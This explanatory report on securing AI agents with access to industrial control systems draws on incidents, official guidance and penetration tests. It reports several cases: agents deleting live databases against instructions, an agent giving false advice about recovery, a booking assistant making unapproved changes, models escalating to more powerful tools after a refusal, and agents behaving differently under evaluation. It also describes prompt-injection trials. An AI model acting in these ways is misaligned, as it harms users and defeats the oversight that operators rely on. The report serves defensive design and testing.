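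The password was complex, but Carmakal thought the employee had probably used it on another website from which the hackers obtained it, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Colonial Pipeline CEO over ransomware payment* (2021). People had believed that the credentials were no longer valid. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, testified under oath that the profile was not meant to be in use and that penetration tests had not revealed it (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Colonial's normal remote access required a second factor, so the profile was a forgotten exception to a sound rule. Such an exception is also a likely way for an agent's token to outlive a pilot project.

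The attacks on Colonial and on the Ukrainian grid each interrupted an essential service in a different way. The activity of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, differs from both.

| Case | Office systems | Physical control | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid | Attackers wiped some computers | Attackers took it | Attackers cut the power |
| Colonial Pipeline | Ransomware encrypted them | No evidence of entry | The company stopped the pipeline |
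| Volt Typhoon | Hackers gained lasting access | No loss reported | No interruption reported |

Colonial stopped the pipeline partly because it did not know how far the attackers had got. Blount told the Senate committee that even a 1% chance of a compromised control system was reason enough. Let *p* be the probability of a compromise, *H* the harm from running a compromised pipeline and *D* the cost of stopping it. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the company should stop if

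*pH* > *D*.

At *p* = 0.01, this holds if *H* is more than 100 times *D*. That is plausible for a fuel pipeline, and many other operators would make the same choice. A boundary between office and plant therefore keeps the plant running only if the operator can quickly show that attackers did not cross it. Blount said Colonial probably did not know for days whether they had. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the 5,500-mile pipeline to check that nobody had physically damaged it.

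Colonial also depended on its office systems. Blount testified that the company had to restore critical IT systems before it could restart the pipeline safely. It ran small sections by hand, but judged that repairing the IT would be faster than running the whole pipeline that way. So even if Colonial had known for certain that its control systems were clean, it might not have been able to keep all the fuel moving.

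The water utility is better placed in this respect, because its dosing controller keeps working at the last accepted setpoint if the enterprise zone fails. Its engineers would still have to decide whether to trust that setpoint, but they could decide much sooner if the control zone held a log that nobody in the office could alter.

Segmentation may have stopped the attackers from reaching Colonial's control systems, or they may never have tried to reach them. CISA and the FBI reported no sign that the attackers had moved into those systems, but called their analysis incomplete. Colonial disconnected some of the systems itself when it found the attack, and Blount said that DarkSide, the criminal group responsible, does not typically go after control systems.

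Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has more interest in crossing such a boundary. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI say they believe the group is positioning itself on office networks so that it could disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis. A summary on the research site SoS-VO lists the main sectors affected as communications, energy, transport and water.

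The group relies on valid accounts and has kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's (2024) version of the advisory. It also uses tools already on the victims' systems, a practice known as "living off the land", which CISA and its partners say makes malicious activity harder for traditional security tools to detect. The length of this access is strong evidence against relying on monitoring alone, for AI agents as well as for people.

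The group has so far mainly been preparing, so the fourth question is about harm that has not happened yet. Better logins might have kept the group out of the office networks. Once it is inside, the boundary around the control systems is the one that matters, and shared accounts would weaken that boundary.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift is a chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites. It uses OAuth tokens to connect to services such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. In August 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that thieves had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many organisations' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google's researchers later estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations.

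The thieves could use the tokens without the agent. Tokens tied to a private key might have been useless to them.

The thieves then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, a network company whose data they took, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had used them. Customers and support staff tend to paste passwords and keys into support requests, so anyone allowed to read the requests can find credentials that let them change other systems.

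An agent can find passwords in systems it can only read, such as the water utility's archive copy, but engineers leave these systems out when they count the agent's reach. If a technician had once typed the supervisory server's password into a comment field in the archive, the agent could obtain it. The agent still couldn't use the password from its own host, because the firewall allows no connection from there to the server. This is a good reason to keep network rules even when every service checks identities.

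Okta, which sells identity software, reported that someone in the same campaign tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from listed IP addresses. The same kind of token worked against other organisations, so the comparison resembles an experiment, although Okta has a commercial reason to publicise it. The rule would not have stopped an attacker who worked from Drift's own servers or manipulated Drift itself.

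### Agents that deleted or changed too much

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. After the deletion, the agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

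This is the clearest example among these cases of harm through authorised access. Nobody had stolen a credential or attacked the agent. The freeze was an instruction given in a conversation, and it did not change the agent's permissions. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation keeps live data out of the agent's reach even if the agent ignores an instruction.

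The wrong advice about recovery could also have done harm, since someone who believed it might have given up on the data or overwritten it while starting again. After an incident, an operator should check the backup system to see what can be restored, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

Accounts of the 2026 PocketOS deletion are less reliable. Michael Vallas reports in Professional Security that an agent trying to fix what looked like a configuration or credential problem wiped the company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. Vallas did not witness the incident, and he is an executive at Goldilock Secure, which promotes physical isolation as the remedy.

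He also says in one passage that the agent had legitimate access to the database and the backups, and in another that it found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. If the company gave the agent that access, it could have granted less. If the agent found the key, its own permissions may already have been narrow, and the company's mistake was to leave a powerful key where the agent could read it. A credential broker would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the old keys.

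In both versions, one credential could destroy both the data and its backups. Backups protect against a mistake only if the person or agent who makes it cannot also delete them.

Vallas proposes that security software physically disconnect important systems as soon as it detects a rogue agent. Nine seconds leaves little time for that. If detection took six seconds, the software would have three left to disconnect them, and a single delete command may be irreversible once the database accepts it. Vallas also recommends keeping a second set of backups behind hardware whose access rules no software command can override. This is the better idea because it works even if nobody notices the agent in time.

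The smallest of these incidents involved an AI assistant that a customer of an Australian gym had asked to book classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ABC News reported the incident on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate discussed the report the next day.

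The directorate treats the case as specification gaming, because the assistant achieved what the user wanted in a way the user had not approved. It does not say whether the customer's account was permitted to make these changes. The booking service may not have checked, in which case the access was technically authorised. Or the assistant may have exploited a flaw, in which case the incident counts as a broken barrier.

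Either way, the customer could have insisted that a person review the agent's actions, as the directorate recommends, particularly when they may affect other users. But only the gym's software could ensure that one customer's request never altered another's booking. Services designed for people clicking through a web page may have many such gaps, and the directorate warns that agents could find and exploit them quickly.

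### What case reports can and cannot show

A case report can show that a kind of failure happens, and often which limit was missing. A single case of an agent deleting a database against instructions is enough to prove that an instruction does not restrict an agent the way a permission does. Estimating how often agents ignore such instructions requires many more cases and a different kind of evidence.

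Nobody knows how many agents worked with live databases in July 2025 without deleting them, and public reports don't include all the failures. Carmakal notes that companies have disclosed few intrusions into operational technology (OT) compared with IT. Segmentation may be the reason, but there are also fewer OT networks to attack, and some keep so few logs that their owners could miss an intrusion.

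Even a complete list of failures would be easy to misread. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 plants have segmented networks, and eight of ten break-ins happen at those 900. The break-in rate is 0.9% (8 ÷ 900) at the segmented plants and 2% (2 ÷ 100) at the others, even though segmented plants account for 80% of the break-ins. In reality, nobody knows how many plants do and don't have segmented networks. Break-ins that segmentation prevents are even harder to count, because a refused connection usually leaves only a line in a firewall log, though Okta's report is a rare exception.

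The details of a case can also remain uncertain even after several organisations have studied it. The American team in Ukraine could not independently review the technical evidence and relied largely on interviews. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, wrote in March 2016 that the attackers had obtained the credentials "via unknown means". E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack itself as confirmed, but note that investigators had no recordings of network traffic from the time and no logs from the field devices. They report 30 disconnected substations at Kyivoblenergo alone, but "at least 27" across all three companies, a total they say is probably too low.

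The answers to the fourth question are the least certain, because they describe something that did not happen. A second login factor would have stopped the login at Colonial, but a determined criminal might then have found another way in. E-ISAC and SANS therefore discuss how the next attacker might respond to each defence. For example, if operators limited what each workstation could do, an attacker might try to send commands directly to the equipment.

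Even an agent that makes an honest mistake may keep trying after the first refusal. In the ToolPrivBench tests, many models turned to a more powerful tool when a weaker one returned an error. No account of the Replit incident can show whether the agent would have reported the problem to Lemkin or looked for another credential if it had been unable to reach the live database.

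## How can an operator admit an agent to a control system and test the limits?

Official guidance accepts AI in control systems mainly as an adviser to people, but some research facilities already let agents operate equipment within fixed limits. An operator who wants to do the same has to decide which permissions to grant first and how to withdraw them, and has to test the limits before relying on them.

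### What official guidance permits

The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It is voluntary and covers AI agents as well as language models and older kinds of machine learning.

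The agencies are firmest about safety. Because language models can invent information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. For other uses, the agencies advise operators to:

- check first whether an established technology would meet the need;
- push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system needs no lasting access into it;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before operators notice them;
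- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger the return;
- test on equipment meant for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant.

In CISA's examples, predictive models work at Purdue Levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, while language models work at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The water utility's maintenance agent fits this pattern when it reads the archive copy, but not when it requests a chlorine setpoint.

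The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance gave stricter advice in May 2026. They say organisations should limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary. They want organisations to start with clearly defined tasks, expand an agent's access in phases and reduce it after failures. Until methods for evaluating agents mature, the agencies say organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

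The May guidance is about agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. On a strict reading, the May guidance still rules out setpoint requests, whereas the December principles could allow them if a person approves each one. The directorate sets no threshold for "low-risk", but tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An engineer can reverse a chlorine setting in seconds, but not its effect on customers who have already drunk the water.

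### The case for wider use

Agents already do useful work at the Advanced Photon Source, an American particle accelerator that produces X-rays for experiments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searched two years of archived data for failures in the devices that track the beam's position. The agent needed only read access to identify the least reliable devices for repair. Once an expert had checked the procedure, staff could repeat the survey on request.

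Other agents there control instruments. Du and colleagues treat such an agent as a "fallible operator" and never as a safety controller. They do not count written instructions to the model as a safety boundary, because the model may misinterpret them. Limits on movement, speed and exposure belong in the equipment's firmware, the control system or fixed program code, which should reject excessive requests before they reach the hardware. They also recommend a separate gateway for agents, read-only by default, that opens only the channels a task has to change. Changing the agent's code cannot remove this restriction.

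The accelerator is harder to divide than the instruments around it. It has a single control system with a few million channels, and every experiment depends on it. Since the staff cannot confine an agent to its own part of the machine, they restrict what it may write. Most of its access is read-only, and the changes it may make have per-channel limits. At present, agents act on the accelerator only in well-defined measurement procedures. In one, the agent starts an existing routine that scans the magnets but does not write the routine's logic.

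This account shows that engineers can build such limits and work with them, but not that the limits are sufficient, because Du and colleagues describe systems at their own facility and report neither failure rates nor attacks on those systems. A laboratory can also repeat most failed experiments, while a water utility serves the public continuously.

That argument still matters for the official advice, because the risk of a task depends on the limits around it. Changing the chlorine level is dangerous if the agent can choose any value, but may be tolerable if the agent is held to a narrow range and the level is measured independently. An operator could therefore class more tasks as low-risk as its limits improve. This is risky because the operator who wants the agent's help also judges whether the limits are good enough, so the judgement needs evidence that someone else can check.

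### Admission in stages

Du and colleagues propose introducing agents across their facility in three stages: agents first get read access, then propose changes that people can review, and finally are authorised to execute selected procedures. For a control system, it is useful to split the last stage into execution with and without a person approving each change.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for entry | Way back |
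|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read data that the plant sends out, and report to staff | The agent has no route into the plant and can find no passwords in the data | Stop the data feed |
| Propose | Suggest a setpoint or job, which an engineer enters by hand | Staff have compared its reports with independent readings and found them reliable | Ignore its proposals |
| Request | Send changes to the gateway, which waits for an engineer to approve each one | The limits on setpoints and jobs have passed their tests, and staff have practised working without the agent | Block the agent's identity, review the job queue and reset the chlorine |
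| Act | Make changes within the permitted band without individual approval | The operator can tolerate the worst permitted sequence, in any expected water conditions, with nobody watching | Turn the approval step back on |

Even an agent that only reads data can waste people's time with false alarms. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of the water utility's 1,000 pumps and valves develop a fault in one month. The agent detects nine of the faults but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 990 sound pumps and valves, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, about 15%, are real, so staff may soon start to ignore them.

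At the Propose stage, the engineer needs readings from a source other than the agent to check the agent's number before entering it. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The utility could have its engineers set the chlorine without the agent one week a month, to keep them in practice and see whether the agent was helping.

At the Request stage, the gateway itself has to hold each request for approval. At some Advanced Photon Source instruments, the service that carries out commands leaves approval to the agent's software. Du and colleagues chose this so that approval works the same way for every service, but they acknowledge that software without an approval step would move the hardware unreviewed. At the utility, a thief with the agent's token could bypass an approval step in the agent's software, but not one in the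 gateway.

Each approval should cover one value for a short time. Du and colleagues would check the approval again just before execution and would never let a remembered approval authorise a later action. An engineer who approves 1.2 milligrams per litre at nine in the morning has not approved it for the afternoon, when the water may have changed.

Work orders also need limits before this stage, because a job could change the chlorine dose without using the gateway. The engineers can give the agent's jobs a separate identity that is allowed to start tests on named pumps but not to write to the dosing controller.

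Until the utility has someone approve each setpoint, its design is at the Act stage for setpoints. It does not meet the condition for that stage, because its band allows 0.8 milligrams per litre, which is too little after a storm. The utility should return to Request at least until the gateway can check the incoming water independently. Under the May guidance, it could justify Read at most.

Moving an agent to a new stage changes the plant's configuration, so the move should go through the same process as other changes. In their April 2026 zero-trust guide, CISA and its partners recommend reviews by engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff, with a full backup immediately before and after the change. After a change to its model or tools, the agent should go back to Read or Propose until the operator has repeated the tests.

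### Why safety systems must stay out of reach

A safety system protects a plant only if it keeps working when the control system goes wrong. Suppose the dosing controls raise chlorine to a dangerous level once every ten years, and the safety system fails 1% of the times it should act. If those failures are independent, unsafe water leaves the plant about once every 1,000 years.

Now suppose the agent can also change the trip's settings, and in a tenth of these cases whatever raises the chlorine also disables the trip. The expected number of failures a year becomes

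0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011,

or about one in 92 years. The trip's own hardware is as reliable as before, but a single malicious email or mistaken plan can now defeat both protections.

The operator therefore needs to keep the agent away from the trip's limit, its calibration records, its bypass switch and the computer that programs it. At the utility, no service carries anything from the agent to the trip, but a work order from the agent could still send a technician to remove the trip's sensor for cleaning. The work-order service should refuse any order from the agent that names safety equipment. The agent may read the trip's status, because that information only flows outwards from the trip.

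Attackers have already targeted such systems. CISA and its partners list Trisis, malware aimed at industrial safety controllers, among the tools attackers have built for OT.

### What the protections cost

Limits are harder to enforce on old equipment because its protocols often have no authentication. CISA and its partners suggest wrapping these protocols in secure tunnels so that gateways, rather than the controllers, check the traffic. A controller still accepts commands from anyone on the network behind the last gateway, so the operator has to protect that section by other means. Testing is also harder because an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline.

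Limits meant for an agent can also obstruct people in an emergency. After a severe storm, the utility might need a setpoint of 2.2, which its gateway would refuse. An engineer must be able to set that value from an operator's screen inside the control zone, even if the office network and its authorisation server have failed. CISA and its partners warn that when staff wait too long for temporary access, they may set up unofficial ways in. An agent might later find one of these.

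Du and colleagues recommend a lock that lets only one program command an instrument at a time. The lock must expire safely if its holder fails, and an operator must be able to revoke it. Without those features, a stalled agent could prevent an engineer from correcting the chlorine.

CISA and its partners warn that aggressively isolating OT systems can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents. They advise security teams to work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. A more limited separation at a carefully chosen point in the network is sometimes a better start.

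The utility's dosing controller can run without the DMZ, but it keeps the last setpoint it received. If the agent lowered the chlorine to 0.8 just before a storm, disconnecting the DMZ would leave the setpoint too low. A gateway programmed to restore 1.0 after a day could no longer reach the controller. The disconnection procedure must therefore have an operator choose a setpoint based on current water tests. Reconnection also needs care, because work orders that accumulated in the DMZ could all enter the job queue at once.

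### Should software or a person disconnect the agent?

Whether a person can respond in time depends on how fast the agent can make changes. Suppose the work-order service accepts ten orders a minute. Software could cut the agent off six seconds after it starts to misbehave, but a person would need 20 minutes, and the agent could submit 200 orders in that time.

| Type of change | Accepted before an automatic cut-off | Accepted before a person responds |
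|---|---|---|
| Setpoints, one an hour | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Work orders, ten a minute | About 1 | About 200 |

A person can respond fast enough to setpoint changes because the gateway limits how often they can happen. Work orders need either an automatic cut-off or a similar limit. A limit of one order every ten minutes would reduce the 200 to two or three, and it would work even if nobody detected the problem.

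Automatic disconnection can also be triggered by mistake. If software checks 1,000 calls a day and wrongly reacts to 0.1% of them, it disconnects something about once a day. This is a nuisance if the software suspends only the agent's identity. If it cuts the link between the DMZ and the control zone, the office stops receiving plant data about once a day, and an attacker could trigger the cut-off on purpose.

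The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. CISA and its partners want operators to set written criteria in advance for disconnecting plant systems and to give staff the authority to act on them. The two approaches work well together. Software can suspend the agent at once, because the plant runs without the agent and staff can easily restore it. People who understand the process should decide whether to isolate or stop the plant.

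Whether to shut down depends on what the attacker or agent has reached. If it has compromised a safety network, CISA and its partners note, shutting down can limit the damage to lost money. If the compromise affects only a disconnected engineering workstation, the owner may reasonably keep the system running.

After suspending the agent, staff have to find out what happened to its last requests. Du and colleagues point out that a service may have accepted a request even if it never replied, and that a cancellation is complete only when the service confirms it. Staff also need practice. CISA and its partners advise operators to review their response plans at least quarterly and test them at least once a year.

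### What penetration tests have found

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests, which their team at IBM Research ran in 2025, in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. The team tested two commercial products, one that helped programmers find and fix faults and another that let customers build their own agents. The products' developers worked to stricter standards than many open-source projects. The testers managed to run their own code on the computers that hosted the agents in both cases.

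The developers had relied on protections that other operators might also trust.

| Protection | Why it fell short | What the water utility can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the user | A person could miss hidden instructions that the model still received | Show the engineer the exact value the gateway will send, without the agent's text |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden commands | Some permitted commands could do more than the developers had realised | Accept only narrow requests with typed fields |
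| Existing security monitoring | Harmful actions came from a trusted internal service, so they raised no alarm | Compare the agent's requests with limits written for that agent |

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating any code an agent runs as untrusted by isolating it, restricting its outgoing connections and basing its permissions on the current task. They also found that the products did not always log the agent's internal activity, which makes failures harder to explain.

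Two tests cannot show how common these weaknesses are, and neither product controlled physical equipment. The testers had access to the first product's code, although they believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same without it. An approval button or a list of commands could still fail in the same way at a water plant.

### Calculating reach and checking the rules

An operator can find some failures before anyone attacks the system. To calculate the agent's reach, an engineer has to combine the firewall rules with the permissions on each service:

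1. Start with the agent's host and every credential the agent holds.
2. Add each system that the agent can connect to and use, either with one of those credentials or without any.
3. Add each system that a service already on the list will change at the agent's request.
4. Add any credential that the agent can read on the listed systems.
5. Repeat from the second step until nothing new appears.

The process always ends because the plant has a finite number of systems and credentials. The final list will include some systems that the agent can read but not change, so the engineer should mark those separately.

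Software can then repeat the calculation with one or two rules changed, to find combinations of small mistakes. For example, the agent could take control of the supervisory server if an administrator's password was left in the archive and the firewall had a port open to the server. Neither mistake is enough alone, so an auditor who found only one might call it minor.

To check the access policy formally, the engineer writes it as logical conditions and states a property that must always hold, such as "the agent can never set the chlorine outside 0.8 to 1.6". A solver like the one in Progent then searches for a request that the policy allows but the property forbids.

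Suppose the engineers add a storm mode in which the gateway accepts values up to 2.4. They mean it only for people but forget to exclude the agent. Tests on ordinary days would not reveal the error, because storm mode would be off. The solver would find the error and produce an example, such as a request from the agent for 2.4 with storm mode on. If the solver instead proves that no such request exists, the property holds for every request the rules describe, which no number of trials could establish.

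The proof covers only the written rules, which may not express what their author intended. Eykholt and colleagues saw this risk in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that they analysed in February 2026. Its permissions are set at several levels, with complicated rules for which level takes precedence, so users can easily make mistakes that an audit would miss. OpenClaw's developers listed formal verification among its defences, but the repository that held it is no longer available, and outsiders cannot tell what it proved.

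The gateway's program may also differ from its written rules. Here the utility benefits from having kept the interface narrow. The current setpoint can take 81 values, from 0.80 to 1.60 in hundredths. A request can name any of the 65,536 values that the controller's register can hold. This makes

81 × 65,536 = 5,308,416

combinations, and a computer can try them all. The engineers would still need separate tests for malformed messages, restarts and the hourly timer. No comparable test is possible for a work order's free-text description, because the number of possible texts is far too large.

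### Trials with the agent's own credential

To test containment, the operator should give the testers the agent's host and credential at the start, because a trial that begins outside the network mostly tests whether an intruder can get in. The testers should also have written permission and agreed conditions for stopping. They then try to cause specific outcomes, such as a setpoint outside the band or a job on safety equipment. They should work on a copy of the system with spare controllers, because the test may break old equipment in the live plant.

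In some trials, testers should use the credential without the agent, as a thief would, to test the boundary alone. In others, they should leave the agent running and feed it misleading emails or sensor readings. They should also record how long staff take to notice, whether the cut-off works and whether the plant keeps running without the agent.

Test results are less reliable when they depend on the agent's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may act differently during an evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests. Testing a gateway that refuses a value of 2.9 from any caller avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

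Suppose the testers run 300 independent trials of one kind, each with a different misleading email, and the agent never crosses the boundary. If *p* is the chance of a crossing in each trial, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which 300 clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The trials are therefore consistent with a crossing rate of up to about 1%. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clean trials.

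| Independent trials without a crossing | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With a limit of 1%, an agent that received 20 such emails a day could cross the boundary about once every five days. The utility would need about 21,900 clean trials to bring the limit below one expected crossing a year.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the testers wrote only ten emails and reworded each one 30 times, all the versions of an email might succeed or fail together. The 300 trials would then provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the upper limit would be 26%.

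An adversary can also keep trying. If the true success rate were 1%, someone who sent 300 independent emails would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. An adversary could instead try something the testers left out, such as an instruction hidden in a pump's maintenance record. The 300 email trials don't measure how often that would work, and neither would more of them. The utility could test maintenance records in its next series, but it would have to count those trials from zero. It would also have to restart the email count if the supplier changed the model.
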